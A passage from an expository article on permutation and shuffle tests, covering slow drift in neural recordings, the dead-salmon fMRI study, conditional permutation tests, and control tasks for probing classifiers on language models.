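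Shuffling trials one at a time doesn't protect against this error. Suppose a mouse does 200 trials, and the reward is more often on the left for the first 100 and on the right for the rest. The electrode slips after trial 120 and loses a neuron. Across the session, the neuron's recorded activity matches the side rewarded more often (active for left, silent for right) on 180 of the 200 trials. After shuffling, they match on only about 100, give or take 7, so the real match looks far too good to be chance.

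The shuffle treats one slow change as 200 separate events. In the real session, the neuron disappeared once and the reward switched once. If the switch was equally likely to come after any trial, it would fall within 20 trials of the neuron's disappearance about 20 per cent of the time, so the correct p-value is about 0.2. Exchangeability fails because a shuffled history, in which the neuron appears and disappears from trial to trial, is far less probable than the real one.

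In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) used simulations to measure how badly standard methods perform. He simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. In one version the variable switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, and in the other it drifted continuously. He ran each version 1,000 times, using linear regression to predict the variable from the neurons.

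| Method | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test, treating trials as independent | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift (conservative version) | 2.7% | 2.9% |

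In the middle three rows, any improvement the neurons made to the prediction counts as a false positive, so 5 per cent isn't the natural target. The rates also depend on how Harris simulated the drift and may differ in real recordings. Still, they show that holding out test data doesn't always prevent false positives, because a slow accidental match can extend from the training trials into the test trials, even when the two come from different parts of the session.

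### Shuffles that keep the drift

A better null model preserves each signal's structure over time and breaks only the link between the two signals. Harris recommends pseudosessions where possible. If the experimenter generated the reward schedule at random, the analyst can generate thousands of other schedules by the same rule and measure how well the recorded neurons "predict" each one. The 20 per cent in the mouse example comes from this kind of calculation. The method makes no assumption about the neurons, but it works only for variables that the experimenter randomised.

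For variables the experimenter doesn't randomise, such as how fast a mouse chooses to run, Harris suggests pairing the neural recording from one session with the behaviour from another. Four sessions allow only 24 pairings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. If one mismatched pairing did as well as the correct one, the p-value would rise above 0.05. Harris asks for at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.

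Swapping sessions does not control for differences between sessions. If the electrodes deteriorate over a week while the mouse gets worse at the task, the correct pairings will fit best even if the neurons have nothing to do with performance.

With a single session, the analyst can shift one signal in time. In Harris's linear shift test, the analyst drops 19 trials from each end of the behaviour and compares the middle 162 with the neural activity from the same trials, then with activity from up to 19 trials earlier or later. The result is significant at the 5 per cent level only if the unshifted comparison shows a stronger association than all 38 shifted ones. The test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent only if one of the signals is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour across repeated experiments doesn't depend on the time since the session began. A mouse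 that gets tired towards the end of every session violates this condition. When Harris shifted a signal that wasn't stationary, the false positive rate was only 1.9 per cent, but he warns that this won't hold in every case.

Circular shifting is similar but moves the trials that fall off the end back to the beginning, so it loses no data. Circular shifts also form a group, as a permutation test requires. But a drifting signal rarely ends where it began, so shifting it creates a sudden jump. The jump makes the shifted data worse at predicting behaviour, which makes the real data look better by comparison. In Harris's simulations, circular shifting produced far more false positives than linear shifting.

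Simulated surrogates, artificial signals that share chosen properties with the real one, can fail for a related reason. Phase randomisation splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, gives each wave a random starting point and adds them back together. The new signal has the same mix of frequencies, but it always ends close to where it began and fluctuates more rapidly than the original. These surrogates also predict worse than the real signal, and false positives become more common.

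Drift also matters in the clinic. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026) asked 42 patients to imagine one of two movements. Most of the patients could not reliably show whether they were aware. One way to advance to the next phase was to exceed 70 per cent decoding accuracy, well above the binomial bound of about 62 per cent for 90 trials. But the assessment trials came in six blocks of 15, three blocks for each movement. If the EEG changes from block to block for reasons unrelated to the imagined movement, the 90 trials provide much less evidence than 90 independent trials would.

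Shuffling whole blocks would keep each block's trials together, but there are only 20 ways to assign three blocks to each movement. Swapping the two movements' labels makes no difference to an ordinary two-class classifier, so the real arrangement always ties with the swapped one and p can't fall below 0.1. The later training sessions used 60 trials in random order, which suits a permutation test much better.

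### Do rotations in motor cortex mean anything?

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham (2017) used surrogate data to test whether a pattern in a whole population of neurons goes beyond what simpler, well-known features of the data imply.

One such pattern is rotation. When a monkey reaches for something, the combined activity of neurons in its motor cortex traces a loop when plotted in a suitable plane. Some neuroscientists took this as evidence that the cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the population's current state drives its next one. But any two neurons whose activity rises and falls smoothly, one a little after the other, also trace a loop when plotted against each other. An analyst with a hundred neurons and a free choice of plane might therefore find rotations in almost any smooth data.

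The recordings have three axes: time, neurons and experimental conditions (such as reach direction). Each axis has its own simple structure. Activity changes smoothly over time, some neurons rise and fall together, and neurons respond differently to different conditions (tuning). Ordinary shuffles can't preserve all three. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* points out that shuffling time points keeps the correlations between neurons but loses the smoothness, while shuffling conditions does the opposite.

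Elsayed and Cunningham therefore generated surrogate datasets from a distribution that matches the means and covariances along all three axes and is otherwise as random as possible. The match holds only on average, much as the Rasch model preserves an ecologist's row and column totals. The analyst runs the same search for rotations on each surrogate and compares the results with the result from the real data. Other researchers have since used this control on motor cortex recordings from people with paralysis as they spoke, in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*.

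The rotations in monkey motor cortex were stronger than in the surrogates, so smoothness, tuning and correlations between neurons don't fully explain them. This is good evidence that the population has some further structure, but it doesn't show that the cortex generates the rotations on its own. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* argues that a system responding to feedback could produce them too.

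That study also found that whether rotations are significant depends on the number of neurons analysed. Rotations that were significant in the full population were no longer significant in samples with only as many neurons as there were muscle or limb-movement signals. A non-significant result for a handful of muscles is therefore poor evidence that muscle activity lacks rotations. For a fair comparison, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of neurons of this matched size and compared the strength of their rotations with that in the muscle or movement signals.

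### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes called voxels. The researchers tested each voxel for a difference between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this fish.)

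With 8,064 tests at that threshold, we should expect about eight false positives. Sixteen is twice as many, but noise in neighbouring voxels tends to be correlated, so false positives come in clusters and their number varies a lot. The analysis also did not correct for autocorrelation (the similarity between successive scans), which can make each p-value too small.

The significant voxels disappeared under each of two standard corrections. One limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The other limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. No voxels were significant even when the researchers relaxed both limits from 5 to 25 per cent.

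The mistake was common at the time. In a full article under the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted 260 relevant fMRI studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* and found that 26 per cent reported results without a correction. Many researchers instead used a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size. The article cites simulations in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels almost always produced "significant" clusters from random noise.

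The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the salmon, the corrected threshold is 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. A permutation test would need at least 161,279 shuffles to reach it. The correction is also stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring voxels.

The max-statistic procedure, which Thomas Nichols and Andrew Holmes described for brain imaging in 2002, avoids both problems.

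1. Shuffle the labels once and apply the same shuffle to every voxel.
2. Compute the test statistic at every voxel and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat B times, which gives B maxima.
4. For each voxel in the real data, count how many maxima are at least as high as its score, and get the p-value from the usual formula.

The test compares each voxel's unshuffled score with the highest score from any voxel in each shuffle. A voxel counts as significant only if its score beats about 95 per cent of those maxima. If no voxel has a real effect, the chance of a false positive anywhere in the brain is therefore at most 5 per cent. This limit holds for 8,064 voxels or 130,000, and 999 shuffles are usually enough.

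The procedure also accounts for correlations between tests, because every shuffle keeps the voxels of each scan together. If 100 voxels were exact copies of each other, the maximum would equal the score of any one of them, and the threshold for each would be the usual 0.05. If they were all independent, the threshold for each would be about 0.0005, almost the same as Bonferroni's. Real voxels fall in between. The same method works when an analyst tries many time windows or sets of electrodes. Lai and colleagues tested 24 combinations of night, electrodes and time window, and none of their results remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate.

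The voxels need comparable scales, or the noisiest ones will supply nearly all the maxima and hide real effects elsewhere. Even in the salmon, voxels with a higher average signal varied more over time (a correlation of 0.54). Analysts therefore usually take the maximum of a standardised score, such as a t-value, instead of the raw difference.

Taking the maximum can't fix an invalid shuffle either. In a study of 12 people, swapping the two conditions within each person, like the labels on Darwin's paired plants, gives 4,096 arrangements. But the salmon was a single subject, and its photographs alternated with rest in a fixed order, so there was no random schedule to redraw. Shuffling its scans one at a time would have removed any drift, and if that drift lined up with the photographs, the shuffled maxima would have been too low.

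## How can a shuffle keep base rates and other confounds intact?

Ecologists who keep a matrix's row and column totals, and neuroscientists who keep the drift in a recording, both identify a confound, hold it fixed and shuffle only what remains. Statisticians write the null hypothesis as X ⊥ Y | Z, or "X is independent of Y given Z", which means that among cases with the same value of the confound Z, knowing X doesn't help to predict Y.

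### Shuffling within groups

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". An evaluator wants to know whether the marks carry information about which answers are right.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Marked "sure" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Both "sure" and right | 72 | 6 | 78 |

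In the real data, 78 answers are both "sure" and right. If the evaluator shuffles the marks over all 200 questions, the average is 60, and fewer than one shuffle in a million reaches 78. If the evaluator shuffles marks only among questions of the same difficulty, the average is 78 and p is about 0.6. This second shuffle keeps the base rates of "sure" and of right answers within each level of difficulty. On easy questions, the model's answers are more often "sure" and more often right, which accounts for the whole association.

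Both tests are valid. The free shuffle tests whether the marks are related to correctness at all, and they are. The grouped shuffle tests whether the marks help predict correctness once difficulty is known. Marks that only track difficulty could still help someone choose which answers to double-check. Recognising a hard question may also be part of the skill, so holding difficulty fixed may remove some of the skill along with the confound. Ecologists had the same worry that holding the totals fixed could remove some of the effect of competition.

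Different groupings test different hypotheses:

| Held fixed | What the analyst shuffles | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Each feature, among examples of one class | Features are unrelated to each other within a class |
| Word | Labels, among occurrences of one word | Context adds nothing to knowing the word |
| Position | Labels, among words at the same place in their sentences | Nothing matters beyond position |
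| Difficulty | Marks or scores, among equally hard items | They are unrelated to the outcome at a given difficulty |

Even when the groups stay the same, the hypothesis being tested depends on which labels are shuffled. *PerfArena* shuffles model names within each problem and language to test whether the models differ at all. It also shuffles programming languages within each problem and compares how well the model rankings agree across languages before and after the shuffle, which tests whether the best model depends on the language.

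Shuffling within groups controls only for confounds that stay constant within each group. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled labels within each person in a set of recordings from epilepsy patients and refitted the whole pipeline 100 times. The real score was 0.793. The shuffled scores averaged 0.502 and none reached the real score, so p = 1/101. Differences between patients in how often each label occurs can't explain the gap. But if patients move more during seizures, a probe that detects movement would also pass the test, and the paper warns that the test doesn't exclude every confound.

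When the items in a group belong together, their labels shouldn't be shuffled separately. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) tests a classifier that uses a language model's internal states to predict how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, with four possible labels such as "favours" and "challenges". For each scenario, the paper randomly renames the four labels one-to-one and applies the same renaming to every item. Items within a scenario that shared a label still share one, but the labels no longer mean the same thing from one scenario to the next. The classifier can beat this null only if it has learned something that carries over between scenarios.

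An analyst can also hold two confounds fixed at once. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that planning involves two distinct abilities. It shuffled right and wrong answers while keeping the number of right answers the same for each item and each respondent, as in the fixed-fixed null used in ecology. Its two-ability model fitted the real answers better than it fitted any of 1,000 shuffled sets. The totals alone therefore don't explain the fit, though some structure other than two abilities might.

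### Nested shuffles of speech sounds

A series of shuffles, each preserving everything the previous one did plus another property of the data, can show how much of a pattern each property accounts for. Araújo (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Distinctive-Feature Constraints on Segmental Triphones*, used two such shuffles to study the order of sounds within words in 17 languages.

Araújo describes each sound by 24 features, such as whether the vocal folds vibrate, and counts the features on which neighbouring sounds differ, so three sounds in a row give two distances. The joint entropy of the two distances, in bits, measures how unpredictable the pair is. Stricter patterns in the order of sounds give lower entropy.

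One shuffle puts each word's sounds in random order. If each letter counts as one sound, it could turn "planet" into "nptael". The stricter shuffle also keeps the pattern of consonants and vowels, so it could produce "tnelap" but not "nptael". The table compares the results with the real words. Real words have lower entropy than freely shuffled ones, and the last row gives the share of that difference that the consonant-vowel pattern accounts for.

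| Joint entropy (bits) | English | Vietnamese | Average of 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds in any order | 6.77 | 6.80 | 6.97 |
| Consonant-vowel pattern kept | 6.29 | 6.55 | 6.31 |
| Real words | 6.14 | 6.27 | 6.20 |
| Share due to the pattern | 76% | 47% | 85% |

So about 85 per cent of the apparent structure comes from the alternation of consonants and vowels, and 15 per cent is left for finer rules. This remainder is consistent across languages. Real words had lower entropy than the stricter shuffles in 16 of the 17 languages, all except Hindi. In all 17, the distance going into a sound gave more information about the distance coming out of it than in the shuffled words.

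Fixing the consonant-vowel pattern in the shuffle changes the conclusion about the average distance between neighbouring sounds. Compared with free shuffles, neighbouring sounds differ more in every language, which looks like a preference for contrast. Compared with the stricter shuffles, the real distance is higher in only 4 of the 17 languages (p = 0.051). Any remaining preference seems to be for similar neighbours.

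In a 2013 study of English, Araújo found that words with larger average distances between sounds have less varied distances. The new study found this negative correlation in all 17 languages, but even the free shuffle produced nearly the same correlation. It therefore seems to be a property of short sequences in general and not a rule of language.

Nested shuffles work on longer texts too. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much earlier text helps a language model predict a later passage. One version of the earlier text had its sentences shuffled, and another had all its tokens (words or pieces of words) shuffled. The benefit of correct sentence order was mostly gone beyond about 100 tokens. The benefit of intact sentences faded much more slowly and accounted for most of the long-range effect.

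### Two tests for a classifier

Ojala and Garriga's two tests for classifiers also hold different things fixed. One shuffles the labels, which breaks every relation between features and classes. The other shuffles each feature within its class, which breaks only the dependence between features.

Suppose a task has two equally common classes and three yes/no features, each pointing to the right class 80 per cent of the time. A classifier takes a majority vote of the three. Its accuracy depends on whether the features tend to be wrong on the same examples.

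| When the features are wrong | Real data | After shuffling labels | After shuffling features within class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same examples | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Independently | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Never on the same example | 100% | 50% | 90% |

With enough examples, the label test gives a significant result in all three cases, but the feature test does so only when the features are never wrong together. When they are always wrong together, the three features are copies of one clue, so shuffling turns them into three separate clues and raises the accuracy. A high p-value in the feature test therefore doesn't show that the features are independent, because they may depend on each other in a way that doesn't help this classifier.

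A significant result on the feature test means that the dependence between features makes the classifier more accurate, whether or not the classifier learned anything about that dependence. For example, a majority vote over the features has no rule about which features go together, yet it passes the test when no two features are wrong on the same example. People usually describe the test as showing whether a classifier "uses" the dependence, which is a little too strong.

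### Small groups

Each added constraint leaves fewer items to shuffle. A word that occurs once has nothing to swap with, and swapping labels within a group changes nothing if they are all the same. If every item is in its own group, nothing can move, so p = 1.

Grouping can reduce a test's power even when the groups are unrelated to the outcome. A within-group shuffle effectively compares each item with its group's average, which loses about one item's worth of information per group. A hundred items in 50 pairs give roughly the power of 50 ungrouped items. In groups of five they give the power of about 80, and in groups of ten about 90, so most of the gain from larger groups comes from the first few items added to each.

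Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, proved a limit on the power of every valid test, including those that don't use shuffling, when items rarely share a value of the confound. A 2026 paper with the same main title studied how to choose the groups. In a model where the confound has a linear effect, it found that groups of equal size are best and that making them larger has diminishing returns.

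But grouping can also increase power, because it removes irrelevant variation from the shuffled results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied whether generative AI has reduced what students learn from maths problems. It compared problems that AI can easily do, such as word problems, with problems that involve graphs or an interactive interface. In its main test of retention, shuffling these labels across all problems gave p = 0.056, while shuffling them only among problems of similar difficulty gave p = 0.027. Only the second value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so researchers should choose the grouping before they see the results to avoid picking whichever shuffle gives the lower p-value.

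### When no two items match exactly

A confound such as answer length rarely takes exactly the same value twice, so analysts often divide it into bins and shuffle within each bin. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that this loses the guarantee on false positives, because items in the same bin still differ in the confound.

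Suppose the confound is spread evenly over its range, and X and Y each equal the confound plus independent noise with the same variance as the confound. If the confound is divided into four equal bins, 1/16 of its variance remains within each bin, which leaves a correlation of 1/17 between X and Y there. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would produce false positives about 14 per cent of the time with 100 items, 58 per cent with 1,000 and nearly always with 10,000. Narrower bins reduce the bias but contain fewer items to shuffle.

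No test can avoid this difficulty without further assumptions. Suppose a test keeps false positives at or below a chosen rate, say 5 per cent, for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that such a test detects any real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

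The theorem is plausible because of cases like this one. Suppose the digits of Z far beyond the decimal point determine both X and Y. X and Y would then be independent given Z, but in any finite data set they would appear to depend on each other directly. A test that never reports direct dependence in such a case can't detect it when it is real either. The theorem applies only when Z is continuous. If Z takes just a few values, the analyst can test within each group that shares a value of Z and combine the results.

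The analyst therefore has to use knowledge of the subject to rule out some possibilities in advance. Binning assumes smoothness, meaning that items with similar values of the confound behave similarly. Shah and Peters offer a test that relies instead on accurate regression. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. In large samples, this works if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of items.

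### The conditional permutation test

Berrett and colleagues assume instead that the analyst knows, at least approximately, how X is distributed for each value of Z. Their conditional permutation test makes some shuffles more likely than others. If q(x | z) is the probability (or density) of the value x when the confound equals z, then

P(π) ∝ q(x_π(1) | z₁) × q(x_π(2) | z₂) × … × q(x_π(n) | z_n)

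where π is an arrangement and x_π(i) is the value it gives to item i. Arrangements that fit the known relation between X and Z come up more often.

In the earlier example, the model marked 80 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones "sure". Suppose one easy question is marked "sure" and one hard question is marked "unsure". The probability of these marks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 as they stand and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 after a swap, so the odds of swapping are 1 to 16. For two easy questions, the odds are even. A program pairs the items at random, swaps or keeps each pair's marks according to these odds, and repeats the process. Berrett and colleagues repeated it 50 times in their experiments. The p-value then comes from the usual formula.

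If q is slightly wrong, the false positive rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the whole set of X values. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0.03, a test at the 5 per cent level has a false positive rate of at most 8 per cent.

For a model with k parameters and n test items, estimating q this accurately takes far more than n × k extra examples. But those examples need only X and Z, not Y. They can be easy for an AI evaluator to collect, because running the model on more questions to see how often it is "sure" doesn't require an answer key.

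Berrett and colleagues used the method on data from a bike-sharing scheme in Washington, D.C., to test whether ride duration is related to user type, date or day of the week, given the route and the time of day. They estimated the distribution of durations from 149,912 rides in September and November 2011 and tested 7,346 rides from October. For user type (member or casual), p was 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles. It was 0.11 for the date and 0.20 for the day of the week. Few rides would have had exactly the same route and starting time, so an exact within-group shuffle would have had few rides to swap.

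### Why one shuffle is too few

In a permutation test, too few shuffles only reduce power. But some studies subtract a shuffled score from the real one and report the difference, so any noise in the shuffled score becomes part of the result.

In a study of context, for example, Barenholtz subtracted the benefit of scrambled text from that of ordered text and found that the difference falls with distance d roughly as 1/d^α, with α averaging 1.04 over ten collections of text. The main analysis used one shuffle for each passage and context length. Barenholtz then repeated it with 20 shuffles on a smaller sample from nine of the collections.

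Averaging the 20 shuffles made the curves much cleaner. r², which measures how well the formula fits (1 is perfect), rose from 0.66 to 0.97 for German TED talks and from 0.55 to 0.97 for Finnish literature. The average α remained 1.04, so the main finding didn't depend on the shuffle, but the values for single collections did. α for French TED talks fell from 1.43 to 1.16, and the range across the nine collections shrank from 0.71–1.43 to 0.87–1.19. Most of the apparent difference between French and Finnish was therefore noise.

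The original analysis used a fixed random seed, so anyone who reruns it gets the same shuffle and the same noise. Averaging 20 independent shuffles reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20.

Araújo also ran 20 shuffles per language, but one would have been nearly enough. The standard deviation of the entropy across free shuffles was at most 0.046 bits, while the gaps between real and shuffled words were at least 0.5 bits. Each of those shuffles rearranged every word in a large collection of text, so most of the noise averaged out within a single shuffle.

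## Does a probe read what a network knows or learn the task itself?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information these contain, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. To look for parts of speech in a language model, for example, a researcher runs sentences through the model and records the activations for each word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict "noun", "verb" and so on from these activations, leaving the model unchanged, and scores the probe on new sentences.

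A high score may mean that the network computes each word's part of speech and the probe only reads it off. But the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training data that "dog" is usually a noun. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because "dog" appears in those too. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

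### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) one randomly drawn tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every training sentence and every test sentence. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag, so it can only guess on words that were missing from its training data. Then

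selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using news text and 45 tags. The percentages in the table are for the first of ELMo's two context-sensitive layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
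| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real task may well come from memorising. Shrinking the layer to ten units removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

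The larger probe also made different mistakes. It often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe correctly tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs of "name" and "plural" into a category that the network itself hadn't assigned.

But a complex probe with low selectivity may still have found something. In another task, probes had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control version, the correct answer for a given word type was always the word itself, always the first word in the sentence or always the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. The simplest probe scored only 89.0 on the real task, so some information about syntax may be present in a form that simple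 probes can't extract.

Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's first and second layers differently. Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second. With a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang got 97.2 per cent accuracy for the first layer and 96.6 for the second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. They suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there, and the probe uses them as a shortcut.

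That is a plausible explanation for a gap of 0.6 points, but it doesn't mean the second layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer is more selective only because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise, without encoding their tags any differently.

### One random label per example

Many later studies use a simpler control. They give each example its own random label, or shuffle the labels among the examples, and subtract the resulting accuracy. This omits the part of the control task that measures memorisation.

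Suppose there are two equally common tags, each word has its usual tag in 90 per cent of its occurrences, and every test word also appears in the training data. One probe memorises each word's usual tag, which makes it 90 per cent accurate. Another has no information about the word's identity and uses only the context, with the same 90 per cent accuracy.

| Expected accuracy | Real tags | One random tag per word | One random tag per occurrence |
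|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that memorises words | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Probe that uses only context | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Selectivity is −10 points for the memorising probe and 40 points for the other when each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears. It is 40 points for both probes when every occurrence of a word gets its own random tag.

No probe could do better in the last column. A test example's random label is independent of its activations and of everything in the training data. If label k has probability p_k and the probe gives that answer with frequency q_k, its expected accuracy is

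q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K p_K

which can't exceed the largest p_k, the base rate of the most common label. If all K labels are equally common, the sum is 1/K for every probe, from the simplest to the most flexible. "Selectivity" is then just accuracy above the base rate. (With equally common labels, the same holds if the researcher shuffles only the training labels and tests on the real ones.) A flexible probe can fit random labels on its own training examples, so scoring it there would show its capacity, but these studies score it on examples it hasn't seen.

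*Inside the Loop* (2026) trains small language models to follow a chain of links from node to node, then probes them for the nodes along the way. It trains the probes on 4,000 prompts and tests them on 1,000 others, with no chain in both sets. Its selectivity measure, for which it cites Hewitt and Liang, is the probe's score minus the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The paper notes that this difference approaches one when a node is linearly readable. That can happen only if the shuffled score is close to zero, so the subtraction changes very little.

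A mistaken base rate is a more serious problem because it can inflate a probe's selectivity. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, probed five versions of a vision-language model for the correct answers to 191 multiple-choice questions, using five-fold cross-validation. Their control assigned each question a letter from A to D at random, with equal probability, so any probe should score about 25 per cent on it. But the correct answer was A for 71 of the questions and D for only 23, so always answering A would score 37 per cent on the real task. At the point where the model produces its answer, the five probes scored between 48.7 and 69.1 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity above 25 points for each. The weakest probe beats "always A" by only 11.5 points. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing their random tags at the same frequencies as the real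 ones.

Zhang and colleagues also probed an earlier point, where the model feeds an internal state back into itself. They report selectivity under 10 points there for every version, although one probe scored 41.9 per cent. That would require its control probe to have scored 32 per cent or more, which would be unusual luck. Four of the five probes scored lower than always answering A would, so the paper's claim that the answer is hard to read there looks right for those four, but the random labels add no evidence for it.

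Sometimes a control doesn't address the objection it was meant to answer. *To See or To Please* (2026) found that a probe could tell with at least 99 per cent accuracy whether a vision-language model had received a normal image or was in a "blind" condition. To rule out the possibility that any two sets of inputs would separate this easily, the paper assigned random labels to the normal inputs and got average accuracies of about 48 per cent. But random labels split one set of inputs into two groups with no systematic difference between them. A better control would use two sets that differ systematically in a way unrelated to the claim.

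*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sensibly advises researchers to report control-task baselines, but it defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". Someone who follows that definition could easily leave out the rule that every occurrence of a word shares a label.

### What shuffled labels are still good for

If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats the base rate by more than chance would explain, information has probably leaked from the training set to the test set.

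Repeating the shuffle can also show how high a probe can score by luck alone. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* trained probes on 38,912 numbers per participant and shuffled the diagnoses 100 times. For telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the real score was 0.670 and the shuffled scores averaged 0.517. The shuffled scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the gap is only weak evidence of a real effect (p = 0.099). For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy participants, the score was 0.860 and p was 0.0099, the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles. This use of the shuffle is an ordinary permutation test of whether the activations predict the labels at all.

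*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) divides each probe's error by the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. The control's input is the true physical state, not a model's activations, and the same control error is used for every model. Dividing by it therefore puts different physical quantities on a common scale, but does not measure what any probe could memorise.

A control probe can also show that a high score is too easy to achieve. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted a probe as right if the correct answer was among its top ten predictions, including on a task with only about eight possible colours. A probe that listed all the colours every time would nearly always pass. For one Llama model, the real probe scored 0.824 and the control 0.882, and in all six models the control did at least as well as the real probe. This comparison kept the paper from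 reporting six false positives, though checking the base rate would have done so too. The paper then concludes that no decoder it tried could recover any structure specific to this task, but the test is poor evidence for that because a probe can pass it without using the input.

To test whether a probe uses surface features of the text, it is better to compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies how language models explain people's behaviour in short scenarios. It leaves whole types of scenario out of the training data and, besides shuffling labels, trains a classifier on sequences of three to five characters from the scenario's text. If that classifier performs as well as the probe, the network's activations have added nothing beyond what those short sequences provide.

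### Does the control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that a control task "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this isn't quite true. They turned the task into a prompt for GPT-2, an early language model, and trained a short prefix to make the model answer with the right tag, instead of training a classifier on the model's activations. They compared this method with ordinary probes, on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

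| Accuracy (%) | Real tags, trained | Control, trained | Real tags, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the random network it barely beats always giving the most common tag (12.6 per cent), so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the control scores, which fall for every method when the weights are random. The random tags aren't in the network, but the probe has to identify each word before it can look up the tag, and some networks make that much easier than others.

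This is a good objection to using selectivity to rank probes, because a control score depends on the network as well as the probe, and a high score may reflect a network that makes the control task easier. The objection weakens the original ELMo comparison less, because Hewitt and Liang already treated control accuracy as a sign of how easily a probe could identify words in each layer.

### Information and effort

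Tiago Pimentel and colleagues made a more radical objection in 2020. They argued that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations carry about a property should use the most complex probe available (summarised in Belinkov's 2021 review, *Probing Classifiers*).

The reason is that every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the property z:

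I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − CE

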